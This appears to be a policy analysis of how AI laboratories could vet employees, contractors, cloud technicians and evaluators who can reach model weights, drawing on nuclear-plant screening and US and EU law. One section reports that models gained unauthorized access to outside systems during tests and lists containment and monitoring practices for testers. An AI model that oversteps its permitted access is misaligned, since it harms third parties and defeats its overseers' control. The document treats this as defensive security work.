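Encryption could reduce the need to trust these operators. If data stays encrypted until it is inside the AI chip, someone who controls the server around the chip can't read it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) finds that current commercial chips don't fully achieve this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected part of the server's main processor to isolate their memory. Commercial products of this kind also aren't designed to resist physical attacks, so a technician who can open the server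 is a greater concern than one who can only log in.

A person's employer can be a poor guide to the risk they pose. A staffing-agency engineer may do the same work as a permanent employee and have the same account access. In May 2025 a speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, and expected laboratories to move more weights into data centers. Until a laboratory does so, a temporary engineer on a team that keeps weights on laptops could have more direct access to them than most of the company's own staff.

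Data-labeling contractors write examples for a model to learn from, or judge its answers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying it trained its Claude 4 models partly on data from labeling services and paid contractors. Labeling doesn't require access to weights, but a labeler could submit bad examples or reveal what a laboratory is trying to teach its next model. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a medium risk for tampering and a high risk for helping someone rebuild a model's abilities.

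Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access for them:

- With black-box access, they can send the model questions and see its answers.
- With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, and may be able to retrain it on their own data.
- With white-box access, they can see everything, including the weights.

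An evaluator with deeper access can judge a model more accurately, but could also do more damage. European rules are likely to increase the number of people with such access, because companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give independent evaluators sufficient access, including to a model's internals where appropriate.

Customers can greatly increase the number of people who can reach a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, estimated that this gave thousands of people access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). Most could presumably use the model but not copy it. But when a cloud company resells a model from its own data centers,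 some of its staff maintain the servers that hold the weights.

### What Anthropic asks of its testers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in detail what the company wants from its partners. Anthropic published it on August 31, a month after reporting that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. An outside partner's test environment had an open internet connection that should have been closed.

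Anthropic then asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the tests in a sealed environment that normally has no internet access, and keep the keys to the model outside it.
- Check the environment for ways to escape before starting.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor each test as it runs, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

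These practices are meant to control what the model does. They set no requirements for the partner's staff, such as background checks, a limit on how many people may use the model, or a duty to report an employee who becomes a concern. The omission is understandable because nobody had accused the partner's staff of misconduct, but a sealed environment does little to stop an authorized tester from misusing the model. Monitoring would help only if someone the tester didn't control reviewed the results.

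Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This may protect the weights more than a better background check would, because a person without access can't misuse it. The post doesn't give the number of accounts before or after, or how many belonged to contractors. Anthropic was preparing practices for partners who use Claude Mythos 5, a later model that runs without cyber safeguards.

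Hurel and colleagues propose controls against model theft that include security screening of personnel, for which the developer and the evaluator would be jointly responsible. They also suggest vetting outside organizations and assessing an evaluator's security before granting access. They don't specify which records to check, how far back to look or what should disqualify someone. A laboratory that followed the advice would have to write for itself most of the rules that section 73.56 sets out for a nuclear plant.

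### Security levels, and the insiders they leave out

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced five security levels, which much of the later work uses. Each describes the strongest attacker that a laboratory should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
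| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

SL3 is the first security level that covers insiders, but an insider may also be working for a more powerful attacker. A laboratory that is ready for a data-center technician who steals weights to sell them could still have little chance of stopping one whom a foreign intelligence service has trained and paid.

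In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, included a security standard called ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3. The standard covered "basic" insider risk but explicitly excluded insiders working for a state and people who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. It therefore left out the people who could most easily steal a model. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so this shows only its earlier position.

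A practical argument for such an exclusion is that stopping a trusted engineer who knows the systems well is very hard, and a company shouldn't claim protection that it can't provide. But the exclusion makes screening more important, because the laboratory then relies on those people's honesty. FAI's analysis *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes sophisticated insiders among the threats.

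The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, builds on RAND's work. It wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its first draft standard, published in March 2026, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would place every job in one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5:

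| | SenL-1 | SenL-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical access | Ordinary company systems | Custody of model weights |
| Checks | Disclosure form and baseline checks | The same form, plus interviews with the person and references |
| Monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |
| Repeat screening | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |
| Agreements | Standard confidentiality terms | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after they leave |

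Even the lowest level would require repeat screening much more often than nuclear plants do, which recheck criminal records every three or five years. The disclosure form is modeled on Standard Form 86, the questionnaire for federal clearances. But a laboratory could check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. Without a law like the one that gives nuclear plants access to FBI records, it might have no reliable way to verify detailed answers about someone's past.

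Outside developers who work on critical components would also receive sensitivity levels, and suppliers would have to pass security requirements down to their subcontractors. Other vendors would mostly need escorts. Under the draft, only people at SenL-5 may enter a "Red Zone" (an area where someone could reach protected information) without an escort, and even they may not be there alone.

When a technician comes to replace a faulty power unit in a Red Zone, a SenL-5 employee must stay with her throughout the visit, and the laboratory must log what she does. This would work for occasional repairs, but at a large data center where parts fail every day, the laboratory would need many highly vetted people to escort technicians. Like escorts at nuclear plants, they might also know too little about the equipment to notice tampering. The draft therefore also calls for inspecting and testing components.

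The SL5 Task Force admits that private screening has limits and that laboratories may need the government's help. Its later text, *Personnel Screening*, offers two options. The government could investigate people and decide whether to clear them, which would give the strongest assurance but might require a new law. Alternatively, laboratories could apply the sensitivity levels themselves.

The SL5 Task Force hasn't settled some hard questions about the second route, including how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard and whether close monitoring is feasible in states that restrict it. The draft would also let a company's own chief security officer certify its facilities, and the task force asks whether this would provide meaningful assurance. A nuclear licensee also makes its own access decisions, but the NRC can inspect its program and penalize it. No regulator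 would oversee a laboratory in this way if it adopted the draft voluntarily.

### Incidents involving vendors' own staff

The clearest recent case of a reported insider at a vendor involves Anthropic's Mythos model. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group reportedly used the login credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that members then guessed where the model was from details about Anthropic's practices that had leaked from another vendor, Mercor.

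The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it got in. The contractor's part is less certain. The Next Web writes only that a current employee of the contractor "appears to have been involved". Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no indication that the activity had spread to its own systems. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for hacking, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story on April 21.

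A nuclear-style background investigation might not have stopped this. The forum's members gathered information about unreleased AI models, and an enthusiast like that may have no criminal record, no debts and good references. Coworkers might have heard him talk about the forum. Technical controls probably had a better chance, for example by accepting his credentials only from a company computer or alerting Anthropic when several people used one account.

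In a second case, the data-labeling company Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling, in September 2025. Scale accuses Ling of taking more than 100 confidential files, some about Scale's plans for a major customer, and passing them to Mercor when he moved there, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). These are Scale's allegations, and they concern its business documents, not a laboratory's model. But vendors such as Mercor work for several competing laboratories at once, so an employee who changes jobs could take one customer's secrets to a company that also works for that customer's rivals.

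### Attacks from outside, and mistakes

Mercor recruits experts, such as doctors and lawyers, to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In 2026, hackers attacked it through LiteLLM, a free software tool that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. They planted code in the tool that collected login credentials from the companies that installed it. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

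The infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan describes unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed laboratories' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data.

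Better screening of Mercor's employees would not have prevented the breach, because the attackers got in through software. The case also shows a danger in collecting personal information about workers. Bindley (2026) reports in the *Wall Street Journal* that at least seven class-action lawsuits allege the breach exposed contractors' recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. A full screening file would contain even more sensitive material, such as debts, arrests and psychological test results. A spy who stole those files could use them to find people to blackmail or bribe.

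Other exposures came from carelessness. Hurel and colleagues recount that in July 2025 *Business Insider* found a folder that an Anthropic contractor had left open to anyone online. It contained guidance on which websites workers should use when helping to train Anthropic's models, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. The open internet connection behind Anthropic's July 2026 incidents was also a mistake, but a much more serious one because it let the models reach other organizations' systems.

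| Incident | Kind | What outsiders reached |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's lawsuit, 2025 | Alleged staff misconduct | A vendor's business documents |
| Open folder, 2025 | Mistake | Training instructions |
| Mercor, 2026 | Outside attack | Workers' data, and possibly laboratories' data |
| Mythos, 2026 | Reported insider involvement | Use of an unreleased model |

None of these reports describes anyone copying a model's weights, but weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. After sending out the weights, Meta depended on every recipient to protect them.

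Four cases are too few to show which danger is most common. Companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet, and a careful insider may never be caught. The cases do suggest that screening can address only part of the problem, since two of them had nothing to do with anyone's trustworthiness.

### Evaluators who work inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed third-party evaluators within their laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Most other outside testers receive a model for a limited time and send back their results.

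An evaluator who is present while a model is being trained could notice things that don't show in the finished model, such as a warning that managers chose to ignore. She might not need the weights for this, but she could still learn which safeguards fail, what the company plans to build and where its security is weak. Hurel and colleagues point out that evaluation data, though less sensitive than training data, can help an attacker get around a model's safeguards.

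Hurel and colleagues reported in May 2026 that there was no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to these models. An embedded evaluator therefore has no established set of checks to pass. Under the SL5 draft, she would need an escort in any Red Zone unless she had passed the highest level of screening, which is meant for the custodians of the weights. An escort chosen by the laboratory would make it harder for her to speak privately with its staff.

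The draft's other conditions would also be a poor fit for an outside evaluator. From SenL-3 upward, people must accept restrictions on outside employment, but an evaluation organization may need to send the same expert to two competing laboratories. At SenL-5, they must also accept restrictions after they leave, which could limit what an evaluator may later do or say about the company. Evaluators would probably need separate terms that protect the laboratory's secrets but still allow them to report a danger.

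A laboratory has good reason to check anyone who will work near its models, including evaluators, who could be spies or careless with a laptop. But if the laboratory can reject an evaluator on the basis of a confidential file, it can also use that power to keep out a critic. Nuclear plants have less power over the people who oversee them. NRC inspectors are federal employees, and plants don't have to check them against the industry's database before letting them in as visitors. Embedded evaluators work for private organizations, so their access will depend on the company they are examining unless someone outside that company can review a rejection.

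## Which nuclear arrangements AI laboratories could adopt

A hypothetical technician repairs servers for a cloud provider, working on one cluster that Laboratory A rents and another that Laboratory B rents. She leaves in March, and the provider rehires her in September to do the same work.

If she were returning to a nuclear plant, the licensee would have to check where she had worked in those six months. No comparable rule applies to either laboratory. The provider follows its own hiring rules, and the laboratories may not know her name.

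Laboratories could adopt some of the nuclear arrangements on their own. Others need the cooperation of partners, who can refuse, or legal powers that Congress gave to nuclear plants but not to AI companies.

### Screening people by what they can do

A plant screens anyone whose duties would let them do serious harm, whoever employs them. To copy this, a laboratory would list everyone who can read or change the weights, open the servers that hold them, alter training code or use a model before its release. The list would include the technician, because she opens servers, but not the provider's accountants.

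The laboratory would then match each person's checks to the harm that person could do. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security article about foreign employees at US laboratories, suggests three levels. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would also face questions about their ties to certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the closest scrutiny. The same levels should work for partners' staff, because the harm they could do doesn't depend on who employs them.

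Listing the people who need in-depth investigation would be much of the work. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. A laboratory with such broad access would have to investigate a large share of its engineers in depth, so it would do better to cut access first and then screen the people who still have it. It would also need its cloud provider to disclose who can enter the server halls or log in as an administrator.

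Remote work makes identity harder to establish. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get US technology jobs. A laboratory could require remote workers to show their documents in person before they first log in. Each worker would have to make a trip to do this, whereas a plant's outage workers have to come to the site anyway.

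### Letting the partner check and the laboratory decide

If AI laboratories divided screening work as nuclear sites do, the cloud provider would compile a technician's file, and each laboratory would decide whether the technician may work on its cluster. Their contract would use the nuclear industry's terms on subcontractors, unannounced audits and same-day reporting of unfavorable findings.

This would stop the provider from assigning whoever is free that day. An audit could also expose skipped checks, as long as the auditors can phone the worker's former employers themselves.

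The main obstacle is that the provider may have more bargaining power than its customer. A plant can send a contractor's welder home, and the contractor knows that federal rules require the plant to be strict. A laboratory may depend on one of the few companies that can supply enough chips, and that company may also be one of its investors. The provider can refuse to show its employees' files to a customer or to admit unannounced auditors. It has some good reasons for this, because it must protect its employees' privacy and the other customers in the same buildings.

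AI laboratories would probably have more success if they asked providers for an audit jointly. Nuclear plants can accept each other's audits of a screening company, and a provider might prefer one independent auditor to a separate team from every customer. The audit would matter because the laboratories can see so little of a provider's screening themselves. Brundage (2026) similarly argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the laboratories' own safety and security claims are accurate.

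Each laboratory would also need people who can judge a screening file. Counterintelligence jobs at AI and chip companies mostly pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, and a security executive quoted there says demand for experienced people exceeds supply. A small laboratory might have to share a reviewer with others, but each laboratory should still make its own decision.

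Outside evaluators usually have less power than the laboratory, so they need protection from it. If a laboratory rejects an evaluator, someone outside the laboratory should be able to review the decision. The three-person panel in the nuclear industry's manual is a possible model.

### Reusing checks after a six-month gap

The technician's absence would fall into the nuclear tier for gaps of 31 to 365 days. Both laboratories could rely on her earlier investigation and ask the provider to check only what had changed. But the nuclear rules for this tier would need some changes:

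| Check in September | Nuclear rule | Suggested rule for the clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, personal history and identity | Required | Required |
| Jobs since March | Required, but the plant can finish the check after she returns | Required before she works alone |
| Credit, references and criminal record | Not normally repeated | Not normally repeated |
| New foreign ties, debts or offers of money | No separate check | Ask her directly |

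The suggestions in the last column are inferences from the kind of harm each site is trying to prevent. If a plant later learns something bad about a returning welder, it can inspect her work and may find the damage before restart. If the technician copies the weights on her first day, the laboratory cannot undo it by inspecting her work later. The extra questions are there because a person who knows the inside of two laboratories' clusters is an obvious target for a bribe. She might lie, but a documented lie would give the laboratory grounds to exclude her later.

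The provider also has less reason to hurry than a nuclear plant during an outage, because a cluster runs all year. The provider can use other technicians while it phones a new technician's recent employers. If it can't wait, the new technician could work under escort until the check is complete.

If checks were reused, the provider would not have to investigate the same worker twice for two customers. But the laboratories would first have to agree on what a complete investigation covers, as the utilities did before they built PADS. They could start from the sensitivity levels in the SL5 draft.

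### Escorts and supervised sessions

A laboratory could require an escort whenever someone without full screening opens a server. For remote work, the equivalent is a supervised session, in which a second person watches the engineer's screen and can cut the connection. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further for operations on the weights, proposing that the system refuse a sensitive command until two authorized people, including at least one custodian of the weights, have approved it.

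Supervision may be more effective for computer work than for welding, because software can record every command for a specialist to review later. It is less effective for physical repairs, because an escort could easily miss a small device that a technician plugs in behind a panel.

AI laboratories could disconnect and erase a faulty server before a technician opens it, then test it for tampering before reconnecting it. This would be cheaper than escorting every repair, and it resembles the old nuclear practice of "devitalizing" an area during an outage and inspecting it before restart. Erasing the server would protect the weights on it, but the tests would have to be good enough to find altered hardware.

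### Access that expires with the job

Nuclear plants re-approve their lists of people allowed into vital areas at least every 31 days. A laboratory could grant access for much shorter periods, because a computer can end it automatically. When a server fails, for example, the system could give a technician access to one rack for four hours. If she later quit, she would have no leftover access that someone could reactivate months afterward.

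This is probably the easiest of the nuclear arrangements to adopt. It needs no background information about anyone, so employment law hardly affects it. Some laboratories already limit access in similar ways. *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* (Wilkins, 2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was letting fewer employees see sensitive information and blocking outside connections unless someone approved them.

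Short access periods can delay work. Engineers who lose access in the middle of a job will ask for longer periods, and managers may start approving every request without reading it. Short periods also do little to stop a thief who needs only a few minutes.

### Sharing refusals between laboratories

Suppose Laboratory A had barred the technician in February for plugging an unapproved drive into a server. With a shared record like PADS, Laboratory B would learn of it before she returned, even if she left it off her application.

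This is the hardest arrangement to transfer, because it conflicts with several laws:

- **The Fair Credit Reporting Act.** This federal law covers organizations that regularly collect information about people's character and supply it to employers, including nonprofit cooperatives. A shared database would probably qualify. It would have to take reasonable steps to be accurate, show workers their files and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days.
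- **Laws against blacklisting.** California makes it a crime to use misrepresentation to stop a former employee from getting work. An employer may truthfully explain why someone left if another employer specifically asks. Volunteering the information counts as initial evidence of a violation, so automatic notices to every laboratory would be risky.
- **Antitrust law.** The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including competition for workers. In *Anderson v. Shipowners Association* (1926), the Supreme Court let a sailor challenge a hiring register through which Pacific coast shipowners controlled who could work on their ships. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and other technology companies over promises not to recruit each other's staff.

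The antitrust danger would be greatest if one laboratory's refusal bound the others, or if a laboratory could use the record to punish people for joining a competitor. The danger would be smaller if each laboratory made its own decision, but regulators would still have reason to be suspicious because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

A narrower version might avoid most of these problems. Laboratory B could ask the technician whether any laboratory had refused or withdrawn her access. With her written consent, it would then ask Laboratory A for the reason. A company's report of only its own dealings with someone generally falls outside the credit reporting law's definition of a consumer report, and Laboratory A would be answering a specific request, which matters under California law. This is an inference from the wording of the laws, and a court might disagree.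 The narrower version would also miss a refusal that she hid, so it would protect Laboratory B less than PADS protects a plant.

### What employment and privacy law allows

The law restricts other nuclear checks even when one laboratory acts alone. The FBI shares criminal records mainly with government bodies and with industries that Congress has named, which include banks and nuclear plants but not AI laboratories. A state can authorize checks of these records for a particular kind of job, but a government agency normally has to receive and judge the results. A laboratory therefore has to rely on commercial searches of court records, which can miss a conviction in a county that the search didn't cover.

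The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets an employer get a commercial background report on a worker if it tells her in a separate document that it may do so and gets her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. Nuclear workers also consent to their checks and can correct mistakes, so these duties don't prevent thorough screening.

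California, where most leading laboratories have their headquarters, adds its own rules on background reports through the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Workers can ask for a copy of their report. The law also keeps convictions more than seven years old out of most reports, unless a regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for them.

Lyons (2026), in *Stealth Stealing*, his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that the California law effectively prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organization, the 2430 Group, works against economic espionage. He wants Congress to override the law because he thinks candidates shouldn't see their counterintelligence assessments. But by his own description, the law requires notice, consent and access to a report, so it hinders secret checks more than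 open ones. Secrecy matters if a report would reveal how investigators identify spies, but much less for an ordinary check of jobs, debts and references.

California also limits how employers can use criminal records. Under its Fair Chance Act, most employers can't ask about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. They must then consider how serious the crime was, how long ago it happened and whether it relates to the job. The state also generally bars employers from asking about arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, unless the case is still pending. A laboratory in California therefore couldn't simply copy the nuclear industry's rule that workers must report every arrest.

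The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts psychological tests that look for mental disorders, because they count as medical examinations. An employer can't require one before making a job offer, but after the offer it can test someone if it tests everyone entering the same kind of job. It can test existing employees only for reasons that are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The cloud provider could therefore test the technician before she restarts, if it treats all its new technicians alike, but testing those already at work would be harder to justify. A nuclear plant can justify the test by pointing to the federal rules that require it. Laboratories would lose fairly little by leaving out the test, which is unlikely to expose a mentally healthy person who steals for money.

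Being largely unable to use polygraphs matters even less, because section 73.56 doesn't require them. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test, with a narrow exception for investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, when the employer reasonably suspects the employee.

If the technician worked in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation would apply. A private company can process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it. Psychological results are health data, which have special protection. Her consent may not make the processing lawful, because European regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse an employer. She could usually ask to see her file. Sending it to a laboratory in the United States would require additional legal safeguards. Because authorization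 can depend on national law, a laboratory with clusters in several European countries would need different checks in each.

| Nuclear practice | Could a laboratory copy it now? | What a law would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| FBI fingerprint check and arrest notices | No | Give access for defined jobs |
| Check of jobs, credit and references | Yes in the US, with notice and consent | Nothing essential |
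| Psychological assessment | Mostly for new hires | Require it for specific jobs, if it is worth having |
| Duty to report every arrest | Not in California | Override state limits for defined jobs |
| Automatic sharing of refusals | Only at serious legal risk | Authorize it, with antitrust protection and a right of appeal |
| Criminal checks in the European Union | Only where EU or national law allows | Authorize them there |

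Several of these laws make exceptions for employers who are legally required to screen, including California's Fair Chance Act and the state's seven-year limit on old convictions. A federal law that only allowed laboratories to do more checks might therefore help less than one that required checks for a small number of jobs. The laboratories' lack of a regulator matters most here, because the NRC's rules constrain nuclear plants but also give them a legal reason to ask questions that other employers can't.

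### Foreign staff

AI laboratories rely far more on foreign citizens than most nuclear plants do. As of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad, according to figures that Just Security cites from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group. The DOE model reserves clearances for US citizens, which would exclude many of these researchers, so the NRC model fits better.

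A laboratory can't reject everyone from a particular country on its own suspicion. Federal law prohibits hiring discrimination by national origin, and it protects many non-citizens, such as permanent residents and refugees, from discrimination by citizenship status. There are exceptions for certain government requirements.

Export rules can have the opposite effect. Giving a foreign citizen controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign person use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

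Just Security recommends judging people by their conduct. Rules for military exports allow some companies to ask about "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there. A laboratory could ask these questions of everyone with access to the weights, including Americans. This would be fairer and would cover citizens whom a foreign government has recruited. Laboratories would find the answers hard to verify, as nuclear plants do when they screen workers who have lived abroad.

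The government could help by checking intelligence records and giving the laboratory only a recommendation. That would keep sources secret, but a worker could lose her job because of a file that neither she nor her employer had seen. Any law creating such checks should include a hearing and an unclassified summary, as DOE's system does.

### Could technical limits make screening secondary?

Perhaps a laboratory should make theft physically impractical where it can, rather than depend on anyone's honesty. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the danger, because foreign agents are difficult to catch. Encryption and limits on outgoing data, by contrast, apply equally to spies and honest employees.

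The SL5 draft would limit how fast data can leave the protected systems that hold the weights. This would give more definite protection than even a deep background investigation can. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 100 kilobytes per second, copying them over the limited connection would take about 116 days, even if the thief used its whole capacity and nobody noticed.

Security experts seem to share this preference. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rate possible priorities. Encrypting models while they run ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-resistant device for storing weights ranked eighth. Government-style background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness but weren't in the top ten for importance.

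But someone has to install, configure and repair the technical protections. An administrator who can raise the data limit can defeat it unless a second person must approve the change. Even then, both people must be trustworthy, or at least unwilling to conspire. The technician can't move into a lower screening tier until chip protections also guard against people with physical access to the machines.

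Limits on copying model weights don't protect secrets that fit in a notebook or a conversation. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the court filing that NDTV describes, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He pleaded not guilty in November, and the allegations remain unproved.

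The strongest protections are also years away. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly SL3, and Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching SL5 would take at least five years and require government support. The limits would also slow research. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions on moving weights could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

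Technical limits should come first because they reduce the number of people who need deep screening. A laboratory that has cut that number from a thousand to thirty can investigate all thirty properly. It still has to do so, since they include the people who could switch the limits off.

### Who has proposed vetting, and who objects

Proposals for vetting AI workers have moved from research groups into government. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo includes personnel security among five needs for a national program to protect AI systems. War on the Rocks (2025) published an argument for treating laboratories as strategic national assets. In testimony on counterintelligence, Feith called for security agencies to follow valuable technology into AI laboratories, cloud platforms and data centers.

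Gekker and colleagues make the most detailed case for government vetting at AI laboratories. They suggest that the government could extend its clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or run selected checks, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. They would cover contractors as well as employees, and they want Congress to provide the legal authority and define which companies must comply. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories. They disclose that Irregular could profit from several of their recommendations, though vetting isn't among the examples they list.

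The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't explain what that assistance would involve or mention cloud providers' staff. It also can't give laboratories access to records that a statute bars them from seeing.

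A Senate bill, S. 5601, would put some pressure on the companies by making the Pentagon's largest AI contractors report how they vet staff, control access and guard against insiders. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, contractors would have to recertify the information at least every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. As described, the bill sets no minimum standard for vetting, but the reports could still show the Pentagon which companies do very little of it.

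Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would require government reviews of powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It does not address the people with access to those models. Neither bill is law, and Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI legislation uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

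The most common objection is that strict vetting would drive away talent and slow the work. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly restrictive rules can make a laboratory less attractive to top researchers. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, criticized AI leaders' priorities, writing that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security. The objection is strong against putting everyone through a months-long clearance, but much weaker against checking a few dozen people who can copy the weights, particularly if the laboratory starts the checks before they need access.

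Just Security objects to any system that presumes every foreign citizen is a risk. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry resisted. Lyons, who wants much more screening, also says new laws should target the Chinese state and not Chinese people, many of whom it coerces. But his proposal for confidential checks could make discrimination harder to detect, because rejected workers wouldn't see the reasons.

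Screening could expose companies' trade secrets. A government that vets a laboratory's staff may learn who works on the laboratory's most sensitive projects, and Gekker and colleagues list trade secret protection among the questions that legislation would have to settle. A cloud provider might object for the same reason if two competing laboratories could read its technicians' files. Each laboratory could instead receive only the information it needs to judge a technician, without details of her work for the other.
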